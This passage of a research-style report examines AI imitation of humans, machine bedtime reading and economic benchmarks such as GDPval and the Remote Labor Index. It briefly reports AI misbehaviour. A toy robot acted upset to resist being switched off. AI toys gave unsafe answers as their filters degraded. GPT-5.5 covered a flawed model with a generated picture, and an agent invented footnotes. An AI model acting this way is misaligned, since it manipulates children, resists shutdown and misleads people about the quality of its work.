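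In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks basic human limitations, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that their tests found its short-term memory and reaction times to be very different from a person's. They add that even a perfect predictor might not explain how the mind works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also distinguishes prediction from explanation, but credits the project with putting data from many experiments into one usable format. Explanation matters to psychologists, but superhuman memory is the bigger problem for imitation, because a stand-in for a person should forget what a person would forget.

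### Simulated subjects

Centaur needed special training, but most attempts to simulate human subjects give an ordinary language model a survey or a description of an experiment and ask it to respond. Models are cheap, can run without breaks and can be used to study situations that would harm people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early results. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) and Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) found that models could often predict the direction of an experiment's effect, such as whether a message would make people more or less willing to do something. Cui, Li and Zhou also found that models exaggerated the size of effects. Other studies found that models misrepresent some groups' opinions and give answers that are too alike.

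Gao, Lee and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues count among the sceptics, published *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Centaur's main result does not remove the need for caution, because Centaur got its high scores by predicting a real participant's next choice from that participant's earlier ones. A surrogate replaces the participant, so it has no earlier choices to work from. The simulations in which Centaur plays alone are closer to that use, and their results are the ones in dispute.

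In their own experiments, Peng and colleagues compared the answers of 1,784 Americans with those of models given detailed information about each person. Across 164 outcomes, the models' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that a sample of about ten real people would give an error of roughly the same size. Surveying more people would reduce that error, but running more copies of a model would not remove a bias that the copies share.

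The models got the spread of answers wrong more consistently than the average. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The models were therefore closer to Model A in the example than to Model B, even though each model had information about a different person.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model given data about one real person and meant to answer or choose as that person would. Peng and colleagues say only two studies before theirs had directly tested twins as substitutes for people. In the first, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. These twins reached 85% "relative accuracy" on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

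Relative accuracy allows for the fact that people do not always give the same answer twice:

relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating their own answers

Suppose a woman takes a 100-question survey twice and gives the same answer to 80 of the questions. If her digital twin matches 68 of her answers, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Dividing by 80 is reasonable because even a perfect copy of her could not be expected to match her answers more often than she does herself.

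However, a twin can score high without reflecting much that is specific to her. If most people give the same answers to many of the questions, a model given no information about her might match 60 of her answers. Its relative accuracy would be 75%, so the interview would have added only ten points. Peng and colleagues also point out that Park's data are not public, so it is hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

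The second study produced Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Its twins were 72% accurate and had a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and the study did not compare them with simpler models.

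Peng and colleagues used the same dataset for a much harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies on subjects including hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and political news. They registered the outcomes in advance, then put the same questions to each participant's twin, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in the prompt. Those answers cover personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics, and took people almost two and a half hours to give.

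The study measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question. This shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives:

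| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629 and Model A, which gave everyone a 4, would score 0.75. Twins given hundreds of answers about a person's character and habits were not statistically significantly more accurate than twins given 14 facts such as age, education and political party.

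Correlation improved with the extra information but remained low. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. The detailed data therefore help somewhat in ranking people, for example by who is most likely to accept a policy, but hardly help in predicting a given person's answer.

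Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across all the questions for one person at a time. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting the typical answer to each question. Comparing different people's answers to the same question is a better test of whether a twin reproduces an individual's answers.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro) and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, but the best correlation was still only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, possibly because Centaur is based on an older Llama model or because of how the researchers formatted the questions.

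The twins' limited accuracy may be due as much to the information about each person as to the models. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program to predict answers to each question from the same personal data. Even when it was trained on 650 other people's answers to the same question, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no one else's answers, did about as well as the program trained on 180 people's answers. So the language model was using the data fairly well, but a long questionnaire does not reveal enough about what someone will say on a new subject. Better models may not produce much better twins without better information about people.

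### How the twins distort people

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, the twins' answers differed by 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal information, but by 0.252 from those of the people they represented.

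The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of models given only demographic facts, with a difference of 0.132. Some similarity is inevitable because the twins had those facts too, but one would expect the hundreds of further answers they were given to change their responses more.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, which the study calls representation bias. A researcher who replaced a survey sample with twins would therefore make larger errors about people who are poorer, less educated or further from the political centre.

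The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were more comfortable with hiring algorithms and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. In a survey about technology, a model's own leanings could be mistaken for public support.

The last is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to know the right answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they avoided some common errors of judgment. One exception was the default effect, in which people often stay with whatever option someone has preselected for them. Twins showed it strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had picked up the famous result from their training data. A model's success in replicating a well-known experiment is therefore weak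 evidence of how it will do on a new one.

### Imitating a friend in conversation

Answering a questionnaire as someone would is different from chatting as they do. A twin might get a friend's opinions wrong but match their jokes and spelling. *Who are you?* introduced the Personal Imitation Game, which tests imitation in chat. A judge talks by text for up to ten minutes with two partners who both claim to be the same friend. One is the friend and the other is an impersonator, and everyone knows each other.

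The researchers first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three friends played a total of 30 rounds, each on a set topic such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned unrelated personal questions, which would have made the game too easy. Judges identified the real friend in 17 of the 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

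For the machine version, the lead author built a program to impersonate him. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search 434,085 messages from more than a decade of his conversations. It also had his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. It typed at human speed, with delays for reading and thinking. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one of the players was a machine.

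In the first comparison, the machine and one of the author's friends both pretended to be the author, and judges picked the machine as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. In the second, the machine competed against the author himself, and judges correctly chose him in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. If the judges had flipped coins, they would have produced a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 34% of the time, and 13 to 7 26% of the time. With so few rounds, the machine would have needed to win 9 out of 10 against the friends to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and the author 15 out of 20 against the machine. His 13 wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the machine might be indistinguishable from him or might lose four times out of five.

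The design also makes the two comparisons hard to interpret. The author was answering two chats at once when he faced the machine, which may have made him seem less like himself. By then, the judges had seen the machine's messages in the first round. People in the all-human games could barely tell a friend from someone imitating that friend, so judges may find the game too hard for its results to reveal much about a machine's abilities.

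Judges commented that they recognised the author's style in the machine's messages but found it exaggerated, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One judge insulted the machine's competence and became suspicious when it did not argue back. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected a player might be an AI.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with clearer results, had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models imitated twelve people. Each chat had only one partner, so the natural baseline for the models is how often the real person was judged to be real, which was 71% of the time.

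Judges were most often fooled by a small Llama model trained on a person's messages, with a memory system that looked up past events. They took it for the real person 44% of the time. Larger models given instructions and a sample chat passed less often, 25% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o, mainly because their messages were too polished and enthusiastic. Training the small model on 500 examples of someone's messages, for less than $5, was enough to match Claude.

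Even friends and siblings had trouble telling the model from the person if they rarely texted each other, presumably because they did not know how the person wrote. The questions that worked best were about things a model could not look up, such as last night's events or where the person was at that moment. Models with live internet access might handle questions about recent events better.

All the judges in *IMPersona* knew the person being imitated. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared judges who knew the person with judges who didn't. They used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitators, all based on a small language model. For each of 60 questions, judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and the five imitations by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years.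 The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile with details of work and education.

The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and they ranked one imitator's replies significantly higher than the real ones. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, so the gap between friends and strangers could be very different for other people. Ranking single replies is also less natural than a live chat, though easier to organise. Still, it makes sense that friends were better at picking out the real replies, because strangers can only judge whether a reply suits the sort of person in the profile.

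Strangers and friends also favoured different methods. The imitator that beat the real replies among strangers looked up relevant memories but had no training in the volunteer's writing style. Friends found that kind among the least convincing and preferred imitators that combined memories with training on the messages. Training mostly helped with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while memories helped with questions about opinions and tastes.

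## How much of reading a bedtime story can a machine do?

A machine can tell a bedtime story in a voice that passes for human, and young children seem to understand the story about as well as when an adult reads it. Machines are much worse at the parts that require seeing and handling things. A machine also can't be the child's parent, though that may not be a failure of skill.

The task has at least six parts. Someone has to choose or invent a story, read it aloud with expression, talk about it with the child, notice if the child is tired or afraid, and be in the room. The sixth part is being the child's parent, which the reader usually is.

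Someone who says that a machine can read a bedtime story might mean only that it can produce the words and the voice, that it can also get the child to follow the plot, calm down and fall asleep, or that it can be the person whose attention the child wants. A good recording of a father reading supplies the words and the voice. It may settle the child, but it can't replace him if the child wants him there.

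### The story and the voice

Language models can write a children's story in seconds, but a parent also knows what their child likes. Northeastern University describes StoryMate, a story-reading chatbot that adapts to a child's age, interests and favourite characters. Its creator, Dakuo Wang, says most interactive story products ask questions written in advance, and that StoryMate is not meant to replace parents. Children can also help invent the story if the machine asks suitable questions. In a test of one such system, *Tinker Tales* (2026), summarised by Stanford SCALE, children added to the story in at least 90% of exchanges when the questions were designed to support learning, but in only 37% when they were more general.

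There is better evidence on voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared two kinds of artificial voice with recordings of real people. The generic voices belonged to nobody, like those in some adverts and audiobooks. The cloned voices each imitated a particular speaker, and the researchers made them from about four minutes of that person's speech. In three experiments with 50 listeners each, people heard single sentences and said whether each voice was human or AI-generated. The table shows how often they answered "human":

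| Voices in the experiment | Generic AI voices | Cloned voices | Real voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic and real | 41% | – | 81% |
| Cloned and real | – | 58% | 62% |
| All three | 39% | 70% | 72% |

Listeners could hardly tell the clones from real people, though they recognized most of the generic voices as artificial. They also accepted far fewer of the real recordings as real when the alternatives were clones, even though those recordings were the same in every experiment.

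A sentence is much easier to fake than a story. The sentences came from a passage about rainbows, and the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones. In Li and colleagues' test of spoken conversation, missing breaths and hesitations were among the signs that gave machines away. Someone reading at bedtime may also growl like a bear, whisper, or pause before turning the page, and this experiment tested none of these.

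A family might want a clone of one parent's voice for nights when that parent is away. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for 83% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of pairs of real clips of one person and 11% of pairs from two people who sounded similar. A child who hears a parent every day may be harder to fool. Lavan and colleagues note that when people know the speaker, their opinion of a clone depends on how closely it matches the real voice.

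### Talking about the story

Many adults stop while reading to ask what a character did or why. Researchers call this dialogic reading, and many studies have found that it helps children's language. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) tested whether a machine could do it. The study assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a picture book about three bears from either a smart speaker or an adult experimenter. For some children in each group, the reader also asked nine questions and responded to the answers. The adult and the speaker followed the same script.

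Afterwards, the children took a comprehension test worth 23 points. The researchers also divided videos of the sessions into five-second segments and recorded whether the child talked about the story or showed pleasure, for example by smiling or clapping.

| Reader | Comprehension score | Segments with talk about the story | Segments with signs of pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, with questions | 11.6 | 13% | 14% |
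| Adult, with questions | 11.2 | 18% | 10% |
| Speaker, no questions | 8.7 | 3% | 10% |
| Adult, no questions | 9.9 | 9% | 9% |

Asking questions raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, and the difference between the speaker and the adult was not significant. But each group had only about 30 children, so the raw scores for the two readers who asked questions are compatible with a true advantage of about two points for the adult or nearly three for the speaker.

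Children talked less about the story with the speaker than with the adult. Xu and colleagues suggest that they either knew less about how to talk to a machine or were less interested in trying. Children's signs of pleasure did not differ significantly between the two, but the experiment gave the adult little chance to be entertaining. The questions and feedback were matter-of-fact, and when a child started a conversation, the experimenter replied briefly and did not pursue it.

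Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same design with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing (*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*). They too found that a chatbot helped children understand the story and learn words about as much as a person did.

A machine may match a researcher at reading to children more easily than it matches a parent. *The effects of interactive reading on young children's narrative abilities* combines results from many studies with human readers. Interactive reading improved children's storytelling by 0.60 standard deviations with parents, 0.46 with researchers and 0.16 with teachers. The margins of error for parents and researchers overlap, so this is only weak evidence that parents do better than researchers.

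*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Some read an e-book with a chatbot built on a language model, and the rest read with a parent. The chatbot group understood the story better, paid more visual attention and did about as well at vocabulary and retelling. The parent group showed more emotional engagement and talked more about the story. Using English may have helped the chatbot, since many of the parents were presumably not native speakers either.

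These studies are good evidence that a machine can affect a child's understanding as much as an adult can. Parents also read at bedtime to calm a child and to be close. For those purposes, the parents' lead in emotional engagement probably matters more than the chatbot's lead in comprehension. Xu told the Harvard Graduate School of Education that AI cannot fully reproduce the deeper engagement and relationship-building that come from reading with a person.

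### Noticing when to stop

A parent can skip a few pages when the child yawns, or make the wolf friendlier when the child looks too frightened. The smart speaker in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not see the child. The system in *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) followed children's gaze and guided their attention around a picture book. But gaze direction alone does not show whether a child is staring at the wolf out of interest or fear. Parents in the study also worried that such help would leave fewer chances to read together.

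Some AI toys, which put a chatbot inside a stuffed animal or small robot, encourage children to keep playing when they have had enough. R.J. Cross of PIRG, an American consumer group, found that a robot called Miko 3 sometimes acted upset and suggested another activity when someone tried to turn it off, according to a May 2026 Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. The article also describes a University of Cambridge study of children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy. Gabbo was poor at taking turns in conversation, which led to misunderstandings and held up the children's play.

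The toys' responses can be a more serious problem. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested three toys and judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm or drugs. The group advises against AI toys for children under five. In its survey of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under, 15% had already bought one.

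PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and two gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of the two, a $120 panda, listed ten places to look for knives in the house. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which is a particular concern if a child is alone with the toy at bedtime. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* reports that all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous household items.

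ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys, and that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that PIRG did find some safety improvements since 2025.

These are faults in particular products, and better models and filters may correct many of them. Cross thinks the inappropriate content can be fixed. She also sees a problem when the technology gets "too good" and a toy offers to be a child's best friend.

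### Being in the room

Having a body may help a machine hold a child's attention. In *Let robots tell stories*, 81 children with an average age of five and a half heard stories from a small social robot, a tablet or a human instructor. The robot held their attention better than the tablet or the instructor did, and the children understood its stories better than the tablet's. Novelty may explain part of this, because children are more used to tablets and adults than to robots.

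A robot can tell a story without much dexterity, but a parent may also turn the pages, fetch a glass of water, straighten the blanket and hold the child. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested simpler physical skills. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

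OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot around packages without moving them, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. Housework was much harder. In 90 attempts, the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none left any laundry in the washing machine.

Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

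The simulation also leaves out most of what makes caring for a child difficult. None of the ten tasks involves touching a person, who is soft, moves without warning and can be hurt. The robot did not have to be quick, and it spent only a small part of each session moving. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds between movements on real robots and reacted poorly to sudden changes. Caring for a child involves such changes, as when the child rolls over or reaches for a hug.

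The low scores may reflect the controls as much as the models. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model, new control software raised the number of successes in ten attempts from five to ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Performance on household tasks could therefore improve quickly, although putting a child to bed is much harder than standing up bottles.

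### Being the parent

Who reads a story may matter to a child even when it doesn't affect comprehension. Horowitz-Kraus, Magaliff and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement of networks related to attention, executive function, and sensory processing*, scanned the brains of 24 children aged five to seven while they watched videos of their mother reading one picture book and a stranger reading another. The children answered about 75% of the comprehension questions correctly for both readers. But activity in brain networks linked to attention and self-control was more closely coordinated while the mother read, a difference that was significant in 6 of 21 comparisons.

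This is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 comparisons, and none of the six significant results remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also did not systematically swap the books between readers, so the stories may account for some of the difference. Both readers were human, so the study does not show how children respond to a machine.

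People can also value a human voice for reasons other than its sound. On all four measures in *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026), students rated video lessons with synthetic narration as equivalent to lessons in their instructor's voice. Yet when describing the instructor's version, they said that a human can improvise and respond to the moment, which no recording can do. The study concludes that they were probably describing what they expect from a human rather than what they had heard.

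Suppose a girl hears a perfect clone of her father's voice through a speaker and believes he is reading to her from a hotel. She is happy until she learns that he was at dinner and did not know which story she heard. A better voice would not help, because she wanted her father to be thinking about her and he was not.

Being the parent may therefore not be a skill. People can practise a skill, and some have more of it than others. A neighbour might learn to read with more expression than the father, but would still not be the father. Everyone else fails this part of the task too, so a machine's failure cannot show that it is below human level. The definition of HLMI already sets aside advantages that come from being human, such as acceptance on a jury, and a parent's advantage is narrower still because it comes from being one particular human.

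But some of what makes a parent special involves ability. Parents know which toy went missing last week and what the child was afraid of last night, and a machine with a good memory could learn such things. Children can also grow fond of machines. In the Cambridge study, one girl told Gabbo that she loved it. A child might come to want a particular machine at bedtime, as some children want a grandparent or a nanny, without mistaking it for a parent.

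It is unclear whether such an attachment would be good for the child. Xu now leads a project that its funder describes in Klingenstein's *Harvard Graduate School of Education* as the first empirical study of how AI companions affect young children and their caregivers.

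## What do tests of economic skill count?

Tests of economic skill mostly count paid work that a person can do at a computer and hand over as a finished file. They leave out a parent reading to a child at bedtime because it is unpaid, and a nanny doing the same because it isn't computer work.

An economic benchmark tests AI on tasks drawn from paid occupations. The skills it counts depend on how its designers choose the occupations, collect sample tasks, define a good result and combine the results into one score.

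### How GDPval turns jobs into a score

The best-known economic benchmark is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the official measure of what a country produces in a year. Within each sector, they ranked the mostly digital occupations by their workers' total wages and kept the top five.

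GDPval used O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, to decide which occupations count as digital. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. This left 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

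Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and an expert's finished response, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

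Other experts in the same occupation grade the model's work by comparing it with the human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Two graders who looked at the same work agreed only 71% of the time, so the scores depend partly on taste.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work is at least as good as the expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first round, 47.6%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led the models tested on GDPval v2, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

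A score of 70.9% describes a model's results on separate, clearly specified tasks, not the share of a job it can do. The score also counts every loss the same, though an employer would care a great deal about how bad the work was. When experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

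### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tested AI on whole freelance projects. They recruited 358 freelancers from the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, including animated adverts, architectural plans, product designs and video games. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5.

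The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

The best system at first was an AI agent called Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Almost 18% of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted files or similar faults, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

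Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

Some of the increase may come from the resources the systems were given rather than from better models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer systems had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each draft. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original tests.

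The same page gives examples of work that still falls short. When a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone, Fable 5's design was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude up close. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 made a badly flawed 3D model and used an image generator, instead of that model, to produce an attractive picture. An automated judge was easy to mislead and passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

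Models do worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but this pattern doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index. This is because some of the index's short jobs, such as transcribing music, remain very hard for models, while models can finish some jobs that take people longer, such as certain coding jobs, in minutes.

### How much each task counts

A benchmark also needs task weights, which determine how much each task counts in the final score:

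score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the machine's success rate on task *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1.

GDPval selects occupations partly based on wages. But it has the same number of graded tasks for each occupation, so a simple average over tasks weights them all equally, regardless of pay.

The Remote Labor Index scores AI systems in two ways. The automation rate counts every project equally, while "dollars earned" weights each project by what the human's work cost. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. The choice of weights can also change the ranking. In the first tests, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

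Weights matter more when a machine's abilities are uneven. Suppose a machine succeeds at 90% of computing tasks, 50% of office support tasks and 10% of management tasks. The table shows its score under three sets of weights, using US employment and wage totals from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*.

| Weights based on | Computing | Office support | Management | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
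| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Number of workers | 15% | 53% | 32% | 43% |
| Total wages | 20% | 32% | 48% | 39% |

The machine is the same in each row, but its score drops by 11 points when management is weighted by pay. Weights don't matter under a standard like HLMI, which requires machines to do every task.

### High scores and small economic effects

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the research group Epoch AI argued that the benchmark GDPval had failed as an early sign of automation. GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on it within months of its release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained "muted". Epoch AI blamed the design of benchmarks, which have to be quick to run and easy to repeat. Those requirements favour tidy tasks with a clear end over the messier work that fills most jobs.

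The article's author also tried to get AI agents to do three parts of his own job. One agent rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of its predictions were wrong. Another wrote a newsletter article with so many small faults that he would rather have started again. A third copied an article onto a publishing site and invented the footnotes. He gave even odds that AI would manage these tasks on the first try by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. The agents he used are now several generations old, so these failures are better evidence of how useful GDPval was as a guide in early 2026 than of what current models can do.

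Patwardhan and colleagues had already noted that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. AI could face the same delay. GDPval measures what models can do before businesses adopt them, so small economic effects soon after a high score do not show that the score was wrong.

Slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, and neither score depends on business adoption. Some of the gap between the scores comes from the kind of work tested, since the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include a lot of visual design, which was difficult for models. Some of it probably comes from how much help models get on GDPval.

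GDPval's requests contain all the background a model needs. To test the effect of this background, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Newer tests make models look for that context themselves. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase around projects that would take weeks, with the necessary facts scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Meeting every requirement is a stricter standard than GDPval's, because a human expert might miss some too. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm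 SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, and that the best model scored 12% on it and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

Even a model that does well on GDPval may save less time than its score suggests, because someone has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time an expert needs when they try the model once and redo the task themselves if the result is not good enough:

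time with AI = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time needed to review its work, *w* is the chance that the work is good enough and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the average total time with GPT-5 is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast, even though GPT-5 itself worked 90 times as fast as the expert.

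If *w* rose to GPT-5.2's 70.9% and the other numbers stayed the same, the expert would be about 1.75 times as fast. That would be a large gain for one worker, but far from full automation. The calculation may underestimate the gain, since experts would probably get quicker at checking and could fix a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which could cancel out many small time savings.

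By August 2026, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The article lists the Remote Labor Index among the tests that go beyond narrow tasks. Its author's favourite test goes further and puts an AI agent in charge of a real café.

### What work the benchmarks miss

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the work that Americans do. They took about 10,000 sample tasks and used GPT-5 to match each to O\*NET's occupations and to a list of 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers. When people checked matches, they agreed with them about 90% of the time. The occupations fall into 23 "job families", such as management or legal work.

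| Benchmark | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.7% (5 of 23) | 17.1% (7 of 41) |
| All 43 together | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

GDPval has the broadest coverage of any single benchmark. The figures for the Remote Labor Index are less informative because they rest on only nine of its projects. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, which summarises the study, describes the first column as the share of "work activities" covered, but the percentages match the number of job families.

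These percentages overstate coverage, since a job family counts as covered even if only a few sample tasks belong to it. Management accounts for just 1.4% of the sample tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although both are largely digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prefer work that is easy to describe and check, which helps explain why programming dominates. GDPval's graded tasks cover only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%, by a more detailed count in its paper.

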